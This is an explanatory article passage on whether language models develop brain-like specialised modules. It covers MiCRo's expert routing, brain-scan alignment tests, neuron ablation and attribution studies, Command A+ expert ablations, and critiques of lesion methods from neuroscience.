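AlKhamissi and colleagues induced specialisation in MiCRo (Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners) rather than waiting for it to emerge. They made four copies of every layer in a pretrained language model and trained each copy on different material. These copies are the layer's four experts, and a router sends each token to one of them. The table shows the brain network each expert is named after and the material used to start its specialisation.

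| Expert | Brain network | What engages the brain network | Expert's first training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | Sentences, more than lists of nonwords | Sentences about language within the other experts' material |
| Logic | Multiple demand network | Difficult tasks of many kinds | Mathematics, logic puzzles, physics |
| Social | Theory of mind network | Other people's beliefs and intentions | Irony, indirect speech, emotions, characters' beliefs |
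| World | Default mode network | Rest, memories, imagined events, long stories | Biology, chemistry, everyday facts, space and time |

Some of the matches are loose. The counterpart of the default mode network is trained on chemistry questions, although that network is known for its role in daydreaming and recollection, and the multiple demand network isn't specific to logic.

AlKhamissi and colleagues collected 3,055 questions from 19 existing datasets. OpenAI's o1 model wrote step-by-step answers to most of them, and another model, GPT-4o, assigned each sentence of every answer to one of the four experts. Training then had three stages:

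1. The program sends each token to the expert that GPT-4o chose and trains only the experts.
2. It freezes the experts and trains only the routers, on the same questions. They learn to choose experts without the labels.
3. It trains the whole model on 939,000 general examples, with no labels and nothing to keep the experts apart.

The division of labour among the experts lasted through the third stage of training. The routers went on sending similar material to the same experts, even though the general examples outnumbered the labelled ones by about 300 to 1. This is the closest the study comes to continual learning, but AlKhamissi and colleagues did not measure whether the division reduced forgetting. In an earlier version of their paper, they also say it is unclear whether an engineer could add a new expert without retraining the whole model. A continual learner would need to add experts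 without such retraining.

Specialisation also depended on the wiring. In MiCRo, each expert has its own attention layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues also trained the more common kind of mixture of experts, in which the experts share attention, in the same three stages. The version with about one billion weights specialised as intended, but those with 1.7 billion and three billion did not, so labelled training, like modular wiring, doesn't guarantee specialisation.

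### Can people read the experts?

EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the team works, illustrates the routing with the example of a dinner bill. Emma wants to split 60 francs among three friends, but knows that Jake has lost his job and is too proud to admit he's struggling. The router sends the numbers to the logic expert and the words about Jake's pride to the social expert.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this more systematically with 50 question-and-answer pairs for each expert. Arithmetic questions went mostly to the logic expert, and questions about social situations went mostly to the social expert. But GPT-5 wrote these questions from the same descriptions of brain networks that GPT-4o had used to label the training sentences, so the test shows that the routers learned the labels but doesn't show whether the labels are right.

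A better test used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated for an unrelated study. The more a sentence was about someone's mental state, the more likely the router was to choose the social expert, with a correlation of 0.7. The router was also somewhat more likely to choose the language expert for more grammatical and plausible sentences, mainly in the early layers, and the world expert for sentences with more references to objects and places. The ratings had no category suited to the logic expert, so they couldn't test it.

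Routing shows which expert processes a token but not whether that expert's work affects the output, so AlKhamissi and colleagues removed experts one at a time. Removing the logic expert sharply reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. This is good evidence that the logic expert is functionally specialised. The results were less clear-cut on broader tests. For instance, the earlier version of the paper reports that on BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, removing the world expert also significantly reduced performance on the social puzzles.

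The language expert doesn't fit the definition of specialisation, because removing it "hurts everywhere", according to the team's conference poster. In the earlier version, removing it usually reduced scores to chance.

AlKhamissi and colleagues see a parallel with the brain in the order of processing, because the early layers send most tokens to the language expert before later layers use the others. But the effects of damage differ. Their paper notes that damage to the human language network can impair language while leaving general reasoning intact, so someone who relied on the language expert's name would have predicted that MiCRo could still do some mathematics without it.

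AlKhamissi and colleagues also used a localizer, a method from brain imaging. It compares responses to two kinds of input, such as sentences and lists of nonwords, to find the units that respond most selectively to one of them. The researchers took the 10% most selective units in the whole model and counted how many were in each expert.

The localizer for the multiple demand network pointed to the logic expert, as intended. According to EPFL, this localizer compares hard mathematics with easy mathematics, so the result doesn't show whether the expert responds to difficulty in general, as the brain network does. The language localizer favoured the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The theory of mind localizer worked worst. In the earlier version of the paper, which counted only the top 1% of units, it failed to identify the social expert. In the later version,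 it did somewhat better in the larger model. It used only ten pairs of inputs, against 240 for language and 100 for multiple demand, so the failure may be due to the test rather than the expert.

People can also steer MiCRo by removing experts. In selected examples, removing the social expert made its replies to personal problems more analytical and less sympathetic. These examples don't show how reliably the steering works.

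### The price in accuracy, and a missing comparison

The table compares MiCRo with two models trained on the same data. The ordinary model has one copy of each layer. The control has four experts per layer, like MiCRo, but AlKhamissi and colleagues did not induce brain-like specialisation in it. MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects.

| Starting model | Version | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | BBH |
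|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Ordinary | 36.8% | 4.8% | 29.7% | 30.4% |
| | Control | 30.5% | 3.7% | 27.1% | 27.4% |
| | MiCRo | 34.7% | 4.6% | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | Ordinary | 58.0% | 14.4% | 48.6% | 44.1% |
| | Control | 51.6% | 12.3% | 45.2% | 42.2% |
| | MiCRo | 57.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 42.0% |

The published abstract says that MiCRo "outperforms or matches comparable baselines". That is fair for the smaller Llama model, but the larger ordinary model beat MiCRo on all four tests, and its leads of 3.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on BBH are too big to be due to chance. MiCRo also stores four copies of each layer, so it needs much more memory. On a still smaller model with 360 million weights, the control scored slightly higher than MiCRo on all four tests.

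AlKhamissi and colleagues also report higher scores for MiCRo after removing the least relevant expert. For MMLU and BBH, they used the best score from removing one expert or none, so the result could not be lower than the full model's. On CogBench, which compares a model's choices with people's in seven psychology experiments, the larger MiCRo models behaved more like people than either baseline, and the smaller ones scored about the same as the baselines.

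MiCRo's lead over the control on both Llama models suggests that giving experts sensible roles early in training helps. A stricter control would keep all three training stages but assign sentences to experts at random, which would separate the benefit of the roles from that of the extra stages. Even if MiCRo beat this control, a split derived from the brain might be no better than another sensible split.

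To find that out, researchers would have to sort the same sentences in some other reasonable way and repeat the training and tests. They could sort them by school subject, for example, or by the step of the solution (reading the question, recalling facts, calculating and stating the answer). According to the earlier version of the MiCRo paper, the method could work with any meaningful division, such as technical fields or languages. If one of these worked equally well, MiCRo's readable routing would be due to labelled training data, with neuroscience as one of many possible sources of labels.

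### How to predict a brain scan from a language model

Researchers can also test such labels against brain recordings. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) took three language models of 8 to 14 billion weights and made six specialised versions of each, for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. Each "expert" is a whole model, not a part of one. They made one set by prompting the models to focus on the domain, and another by training small adapters on text from the domain.

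They then tested whether each expert was the best at predicting activity in the brain system for its domain. The recordings came from 62 people in three existing datasets. In two of these, people listened to stories, and in the third they read short passages a sentence at a time. For the stories, the prediction works as follows:

1. The program feeds the words of the story to the language model in stretches of ten and records the model's internal activity.
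2. It compresses this activity into a shorter list of features, x, for each moment.
3. For each part of the brain signal, it fits weights that predict the response from the features at eight earlier moments. It needs several delays because blood flow, which the scanner measures, lags behind the activity of the cells.
4. It predicts the responses to stories that it did not use for fitting, and calculates the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

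The fitting step, called ridge regression, minimises

Σ (actual response − predicted response)² + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The second term keeps the weights small so that the fit doesn't follow every random fluctuation in the scan. The language model stays fixed. A good score means that a weighted sum of the model's features tracks the brain's response, which can happen even if none of its units behaves like a brain cell.

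Sourati and colleagues located most of the brain systems with Neurosynth, a database that maps which areas studies mentioning a given term tend to report as active. For each system, they ranked the six experts by how well they predicted activity inside it compared with outside it. If the labels meant nothing, the matching expert would have an average rank of 3.5. Their main score, displacement, is

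displacement = 3.5 − (average rank of the matching experts)

If the matching experts ranked 1, 2, 2, 1, 3 and 2, their average rank would be 1.83 and the displacement would be 1.67. To test whether the result could be due to chance, the program calculates the score for all 720 ways of pairing six experts with six systems and counts how many score at least as well as the intended pairing.

### A small but consistent match

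Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of base model, method and dataset, and statistically significant in 12. The highest value was 1.56, in a dataset with only three listeners. Averaged over all 62 people, displacement ranged from 0.17 to 0.49, so the matching expert typically ranked less than half a place above chance. The advantage in the correlations themselves was tiny, between 0.0006 and 0.0014.

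Part of the displacement also came from searching for favourable settings, such as which of the model's layers to read. When Sourati and colleagues ran the same search on experts given the wrong labels, displacement still averaged 0.31, compared with 0.55 for correctly labelled experts. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but the search could account for more than half of the 0.55.

The controls make the remaining effect more convincing. Sourati and colleagues built sets of models that differed in ways unrelated to the six domains. Some were prompted to be experts in subjects such as restoring vintage typewriters, and others were trained on text rewritten in styles such as pirate English. The models trained on altered styles differed from one another nearly four times as much as the experts in the six domains did, but their differences did not fall in the predicted brain systems.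 Another control used prompts that listed words from a domain without telling the model to be an expert in it. The domain experts did better in seven of nine comparisons, so vocabulary alone probably doesn't account for the match.

A model's behaviour didn't always agree with how well it matched brain scans. Training on spatial text made the spatial expert better at predicting such text, but on the story datasets it ranked no better than chance at matching the spatial brain system. The prompted spatial expert ranked well above chance there.

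Specialising the models hardly changed how well they predicted the brain as a whole. For Llama on the largest dataset, accuracy rose by 0.1% with prompting and 1.0% with training, and neither gain was statistically significant. An average over the whole brain would therefore have missed the effect. Prompting worked about as well as training without changing any weights, so Sourati and colleagues suggest that specialisation brings out structure that ordinary language models already have.

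This pairing test could also strengthen the case for MiCRo. In the earlier version of their paper, AlKhamissi and colleagues propose comparing each expert with recordings from the brain network it is named after. If the logic expert predicted activity in the multiple demand network better than the other three experts did, there would be evidence for its name beyond the training labels. Researchers could run the same comparison on a model whose experts are divided by school subject. If its mathematics expert predicted that activity as well as the logic expert did, the match would come from learning mathematics rather than from copying the brain's divisions.

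## Specialisation that appears in language models without being designed

Sourati and colleagues suspected that ordinary language models already contain the specialised structure that their prompts brought out. If so, tasks that use the same brain network in people might also use the same parts of a model, even though nobody divided the model into regions.

Researchers had already seen specialisation emerge in smaller networks. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks on a range of short tasks and found groups of units, with each group contributing to only one task. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues trained image networks to recognise both faces and objects, and the networks developed a separate subnetwork for each. But the 2019 result depended on the function that turns a unit's total input into its output. With tanh, a smooth function that levels off at both ends, most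 units contributed to several tasks and no clear groups formed.

### Language units found with a localizer

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested 18 language models with the localizer that brain-imaging studies use to find language regions. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of nonwords, all 12 words long, and selected the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, that is about 1,300 of 131,072 units.

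With these units set to zero, models could no longer finish "The quick brown fox". Mistral-7B, for example, mostly repeated the word "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were disabled. Disabling only the most selective units, one in every 800, noticeably lowered scores on three language benchmarks. Like the brain's language network, these units also responded most to sentences, less to scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled nonwords.

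Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that this establishes a language network. Some units in a language model are up to 20 times as active as others in their layer, and a test that looks for large differences in activity tends to select them. Disabling such units can wreck a model whatever they encode. A random sample would include few of them, so the random control doesn't rule out this explanation. A better control would use units that are just as active but have no preference for sentences.

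Removing the selected units impaired abilities well beyond language, as it did with MiCRo's language expert, whereas damage to the brain's language network does not have such broad effects. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units could not do any task given to it in words.

Localizers for reasoning gave mixed results. AlKhamissi and colleagues found the predicted pattern for demanding problems in three of ten models, and for theory of mind in four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) then tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. Disabling the units a localizer selected hurt performance on the matching tasks no more than disabling random units or the least active ones. On one set of mathematics problems, disabling the least active units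 did the most damage. Disabling units selected for mathematics hurt performance on theory of mind tests more than disabling units selected for theory of mind. The localizers' design may partly explain these results, since the one for mathematics used only addition and subtraction.

### Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected units by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by how active they were. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They matched each domain to a brain network. Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers. In one pair, the model has to continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on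 the table" with "is".

They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the right answer:

attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the change in the model's preference for the right answer per unit change in the neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and each unit of activity raises the preference for "are" by 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that distinguishes the two phrases equally well but has no influence on the verb scores zero.

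The score estimates what would happen if a researcher replaced the neuron's activity with its value from the other version of the problem. Doing this directly would take a separate run of the model for each neuron. Attribution patching needs only two runs and one gradient calculation for all the neurons. It is less accurate than direct replacement because the formula assumes that a neuron's effect changes linearly with its activity.

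"Neurons" here are the hidden units in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately. Han and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights and 1.3 to 2.5 million of these neurons. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons by attribution. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

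The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, where each task's set contains 1,311 neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means about 300 shared neurons and 3.0% means about 76. Random sets of this size would share only a few, so even tasks from different domains share more neurons than expected by chance. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

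Han and colleagues also tested the neurons by ablation, replacing the activity of the top neurons for one task while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The table gives the results by domain.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
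|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The pattern held in all six models. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy lost was not statistically significant.

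Ablating the language neurons hardly affected the other domains, whereas disabling the localizer's language units severely impaired performance on all tasks. The two methods probably found different things. Most of Han and colleagues' language tasks test a small grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are", and a model can get that wrong and still understand a question about physics. In one of their examples, a model explaining how heat affects a rubber band got the physics right but made grammatical errors when its language neurons were disabled, and wrote grammatically but drew the wrong conclusions when its physical reasoning neurons were disabled.

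The size of the losses depends on the kind of ablation. The main test gave the neurons the activity they would have had on the alternative problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the models, Han and colleagues also replaced the activity with its average, which removes information without supplying a misleading answer. The loss then fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 within formal reasoning, and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. Losses in other domains were smaller still, so the neurons remained selective, but the model evidently had other ways to solve most of the problems.

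The separation also weakens as the sets of neurons grow. With the top 5% of neurons for each task, the overlap was 14.1% between tasks in the same domain and 10.2% between tasks in different domains. Some of this weakening is a mathematical effect of comparing larger sets, but Han and colleagues also conclude that the less important neurons are less specialised.

### Could the tasks themselves create the pattern?

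Tasks in the same domain have similar wording, so they might activate the same neurons even in a model that does no reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights. It got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time in language but 3% to 9% of the time in the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. It usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

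This is good evidence that the datasets alone don't produce the four-way division. It doesn't establish that the division comes from an ability to reason, because GPT-2 is also about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six models. An early version of one of those models, saved before it had learned the tasks, would be a closer comparison.

To test the effect of word meaning, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. They tried four measures of similarity, from counts of shared words to a network trained to judge whether sentences mean the same thing. The best grouping matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, half the score for neuron overlap. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than expected from the similarity of their prompts, though this difference was smallest when the sentence network measured similarity.

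These controls for the prompts don't cover the answers. The attribution scores come from the last position before the answer, so some shared neurons may help the model produce a type of answer, such as a number or an emotion, without contributing to the reasoning behind it. Researchers could check this by asking for the same type of answer in different domains, for example with yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, physics and people.

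Han and colleagues note that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. They assigned each task to a brain network based on what researchers know about that network in general, and describe these assignments as hypotheses. Researchers would have to scan people doing the tasks to find out whether, for example, judging if a rubber duck floats engages the same network as judging if a stack of objects is stable. The results therefore show that the models group tasks roughly as cognitive scientists do, but not that they group them as brains do.

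### Less overlap among grammar tasks in smaller models

Hanna and colleagues got a less clear-cut result from five models with two to eight billion weights. They compared formal language skills, such as matching a verb to its subject, with functional ones, such as tracking which object is in which box. Some neuroscientists hold that the brain's language network supports all the formal skills and none of the functional ones.

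For each task, Hanna and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task nearly as well as the whole model. They ranked the connections with a refined version of attribution patching, then tested the top ones by giving every other connection activity from a misleading version of the problem. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − misled model's score) / (whole model's score − misled model's score)

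Suppose the whole model scores the right verb 0.9 higher than the wrong one, the misled model scores it 0.7 lower, and the circuit scores it 0.7 higher. The circuit's faithfulness is then (0.7 + 0.7) / (0.9 + 0.7), or 88%. Hanna and colleagues used the smallest circuit that reached 85%.

They compared circuits by overlap, which measures how many connections two circuits share, and by cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. The table gives the median for each kind of pair.

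| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 15% | 11% |
| Both functional | 11% | 14% |
| One of each | 11% | 1% or 5%, depending on direction |

If the comparison with the brain holds, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily, but they overlapped barely more with each other than with the circuits for functional tasks. Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs another, supported the comparison more. When a program grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, it put all the formal tasks together. But a typical circuit for one formal task recovered only about a ninth of the model's performance on another, far less than we would expect if a single system handled grammar.

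These results may differ from Han and colleagues' partly because the two teams counted different things. Hanna and colleagues counted complete circuits, which include components that many tasks need, and every circuit they found used the feed-forward part of every layer. Han and colleagues counted only the most important 0.1% of neurons, where they found the strongest specialisation. Han and colleagues also used larger models.

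The choice of tasks probably affects the results too. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test the same skill, matching "this" or "these" to a singular or plural noun, and nine of the 20 formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic in different formats. Tasks this similar naturally share components. The highest overlap Hanna and colleagues found, 43%, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also found shared units across several kinds of grammatical agreement, so agreement tasks could overlap without a general language system.

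Han and colleagues report that less similar tasks in the same domain, such as mathematics and code, still share more neurons than tasks from different domains. An average that left out the near-duplicates would show how much of the 12.9% depends on them. Hanna and colleagues' results suggest that a good deal of it could. In the one model where they tested arithmetic, the arithmetic circuit did not overlap especially with the circuit for choosing a later year, though both tasks involve reasoning about numbers.

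### Command A+ and its six families of experts

A mixture of experts already has separate parts, so researchers can test whether those parts have separate jobs. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this in Command A+, a language model with 218 billion weights. Its router sends each token to eight of 128 experts, and one additional expert processes every token.

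They recorded which experts the router favoured for six kinds of text: mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and selected a "family" of 16 experts for each. They fixed the families and each one's predicted role before disabling any experts, so they could not adjust their predictions to fit the results. Then they disabled one family at a time by preventing the router from using it.

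A family counted as a module if disabling it damaged its own kind of text more than disabling 16 random experts would, and at least three times as much as it damaged any other kind of text in the comparison. The lenient version of the rule used the measured effects. The strict version required a family to pass even at unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals.

The table shows the rise in prediction error, in nats per token. The third column gives the upper end of the rise expected from random experts.

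| Family | Own text | Random experts | Worst effect elsewhere | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
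| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | Not applicable | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family passed both versions. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Every other family except general reasoning mattered for its own kind of text, but also mattered too much for another kind.

The other verdicts depended on how Salomone and colleagues measured the damage. The Spanish family looked selective on one collection of passages, but on Wikipedia articles, disabling it also harmed Arabic. The Spanish family passed the lenient rule by 0.002, and the code family failed it by 0.009. The mathematics family looked selective when they measured how well the model predicted correct solutions. When the model had to answer questions, disabling this family lowered its score by 16 points in mathematics and 11 points on a general exam. The mathematics test had only 25 questions,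 so the 16-point drop was a difference of four correct answers.

Disabling the code family made the model much worse at predicting the text of programming problems but did not change its score on 60 programming tasks. A researcher who used only one of these measures could have concluded that the family was either essential for code or unnecessary.

Command A+ normally runs with its weights compressed to four bits, which might have made the experts' roles less distinct. Salomone and colleagues repeated the ablations on the uncompressed model, and again only Arabic passed the strict rule. They also ran their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where others had reported separate experts for languages and tasks, and found the same pattern. But their Qwen3 result concerns which experts the router tends to select, so it doesn't show that their ablation test would detect a module if there were one.

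The method of grouping experts into families may also have hidden some modules. Each family seems to consist of the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. But expert 30 in one layer is a different network from expert 30 in the next, and nothing in a standard design makes the two specialise in the same thing. If a model had a clear group of code experts with different numbers in different layers, this test would miss it.

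Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands out because it has its own script and vocabulary, which a router can easily recognise, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning share computations. But Chinese also has its own script, and the Chinese family failed both versions of the rule.

### How far the results conflict

The Command A+ results do not refute Han and colleagues' conclusion, because the two studies defined domains differently. Salomone and colleagues found that disabling the code experts harmed mathematics, and they counted this as evidence against modularity. Han and colleagues' account would predict the same harm, since it puts mathematics and code in one domain. Arabic, Chinese and Spanish would likewise all belong to its language domain. Testing the four broad domains in Command A+ would require finding and disabling experts for language, formal, physical and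 social reasoning.

The studies also disabled very different amounts of the model. A family contains an eighth of the 128 experts, whereas Han and colleagues usually changed 0.1% of the neurons. In one of their models, ablating the top 0.1% for a task reduced performance by 18.3 points within the domain and 2.0 points elsewhere, a ratio of 11%. Ablating the top 5% reduced it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of 39%. The same model would meet Salomone and colleagues' limit of one third at 0.1% but exceed it at 5%, even though averaging over the other domains is more lenient than using the worst case.

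The two teams also used different criteria to choose what to disable. Attribution patching identifies neurons that affect the answer, while routing shows only which experts the model uses. In Command A+, use was a poor guide to importance. Disabling up to 32 of the experts that the router used most widely lowered the score on a general exam by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse. Choosing experts by their effect on answers might yield clearer modules, and Salomone and colleagues list this as a next step.

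Specialisation may also exist in a form that neither approach would detect. Suppose two units have activities of a + b and a − b, where task A needs the value a and task B needs b. Each unit's activity depends on both values, so disabling either unit damages both tasks. But the activities add up to 2a and differ by 2b, so a researcher can remove a alone by setting them to b and −b, which stops task A and leaves task B intact.

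Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this kind of separation in networks like those of Yang and colleagues. They scored how selectively they could damage each of two tasks, with 0 meaning no selectivity. In the tanh networks, disabling separate sets of units scored 0.00, while removing combinations of activity, like the sum in the example, scored up to 0.47. So the networks that had seemed to lack specialisation did have it, spread across units that took part in both tasks.

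Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in ordinary language models, but with weaker evidence. They checked whether one set of combinations matched sentences with similar grammar and another matched sentences with similar meaning, but they did not remove either set to see which abilities suffered. Researchers also have to specify which two functions the method should look for, so a success doesn't show that the model's most natural divisions are those of the brain.

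### Does separation protect learning?

Han and colleagues propose that models specialise because separation reduces interference. Brains may also specialise to save energy by keeping most cells inactive, but training doesn't penalise these models for using more neurons. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may need to narrow down the suspects, infer their motives and work out how a bullet could have come through a window. If each kind of reasoning has its own neurons, the computations are less likely to corrupt one another. Training can also improve one skill without damaging the others, so separation would protect against the interference that causes catastrophic forgetting.

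The effect on learning depends on which weights two tasks share. If a program takes a small training step of size η to reduce the error on task B, the error on task A changes by about

−η × Σ (slope of A's error along weight i) × (slope of B's error along weight i)

If each weight affects only one of the tasks, every product contains a zero and the step leaves task A unchanged. If the tasks share weights, the step can make A worse when the slopes mostly have opposite signs, or better when they mostly agree. Sharing helped when McClelland and colleagues' network learned about sparrows. Interference would favour separation only between tasks whose training often changes the same weights in opposite directions.

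Han and colleagues studied finished models and didn't measure forgetting or follow the neurons through training, so they have no direct evidence for this explanation. A simpler explanation may be that different tasks need different information, so different neurons become useful for them whether or not interference is a problem. Language models also learn most of what they know from text that mixes many subjects. In the penguin experiment, mixing was enough to protect old knowledge without separate units, so the need to avoid forgetting may push these models towards specialisation less than it would push a network that learned one subject at a time.

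Researchers could look for the missing evidence in saved copies of a model from different stages of training. If the explanation is right, the domains whose slopes conflict most at the start should later separate the most. Researchers could also train a finished model further on one domain and measure how much its other skills decline. The physical reasoning neurons overlap most with those of other domains and the language neurons least, so extra training in physical reasoning should disturb other skills more than extra training in grammar would.

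Even that result would only be a correlation. A direct test would be to train a model with an added term in its objective that forces different domains to share neurons, and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size. If the model with shared neurons learned just as well and forgot no more than the ordinary one, protection from interference could not be the reason these models specialise.

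## What a brain-region label can and cannot explain

Researchers who disable part of a language model, such as Han and colleagues' selected neurons or the Arabic experts in Command A+, learn which abilities depend on it but not what it computes. Naming a module after the hippocampus helps explain what it computes only if the module works like the hippocampus and neuroscientists understand how the hippocampus works. The module may resemble the hippocampus only in other ways, and neuroscientists may know less about the region than its familiar name suggests.

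### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much the usual methods of neuroscience reveal by applying them to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip ran early home computers and game consoles. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that let them record and disable each of its 3,510 transistors, and they treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours. They already knew how the chip works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using circuits such as adders and registers (small stores for numbers).

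Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling a transistor stopped all three games in 1,560 cases, two games in 200, only one game in 186, and none in the rest. A neuroscientist who interpreted this like a lesion study in animals might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call such a reading "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game.

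Other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area of the chip helps to predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it missed the influence in the other direction during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. Some of the findings were true, but nobody could have worked out from them that the chip repeatedly fetches, decodes and executes instructions.

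By one standard that Jonas and Kording discuss, people understand a part when they can describe its inputs, outputs and the steps between them well enough to build a replacement. Removing MiCRo's logic expert and seeing mathematics scores fall doesn't come close to meeting this standard, and neither does most knowledge of brain regions. Jonas and Kording note that neuroscientists divide the brain mainly by anatomy, disagree about the divisions, and generally don't know how an area's output depends on its input. An engineer who knows that a circuit is an adder can predict its output for any input, but the label "hippocampus" doesn't allow such predictions.

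### What might have worked better

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) object that the chip's "behaviour" was ten seconds of activity with nobody playing. They would first study the game, including how objects move, how players score and what the joystick does, to work out what the chip has to accomplish, and only then look for the circuits responsible. For a continual learner, this would mean defining a job such as "store a new pairing after one exposure and recall it from a fragment" before looking for a module that does it.

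Removing one part at a time can also mislead. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes a small evolved network that played Space Invaders and averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves. Silencing one of its neurons made almost no difference, but cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Without that connection, the neuron still sends signals, which may now be wrong, whereas a silenced neuron sends none.

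Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also removed elements in combination. They calculated each element's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the score when it is added to different sets of other elements. Suppose either of two units is enough to score 100 points. Removing just one doesn't lower the score, so single lesions would make both look unimportant. But whichever unit is added first raises the score by 100 points and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a value of 50. In the Space Invaders network, the neuron that had seemed unimportant got the highest Shapley value of any neuron.

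Removing HiCL's "CA3" stage didn't reduce accuracy, but another part might have compensated for the loss. Removing both parts together would test that. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, but MiCRo has only four experts, so researchers could test all 16 combinations. Shapley values calculated from those tests would measure how much each expert contributes, but wouldn't show what it computes.

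Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that artificial networks are a better test of these methods than a chip because they resemble brains more closely and nobody knows their algorithms in advance. Researchers therefore can't steer an analysis towards the expected answer, and have to use its result to make a prediction they can test in a new experiment. Lindsay cites studies in which the selectivity of single units mattered much less for performance than neuroscientists tend to assume, and another in which features unrelated to a network's function affected the distances that representational similarity analysis compares. She also quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding", which applies to familiar brain labels too.

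Another difference is that the chip's hierarchy of modules is known. According to Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, nobody knows whether a similar hierarchy can summarise the brain. If it can't, brain regions may be a poor guide to dividing up a network, even if engineers copy them faithfully.

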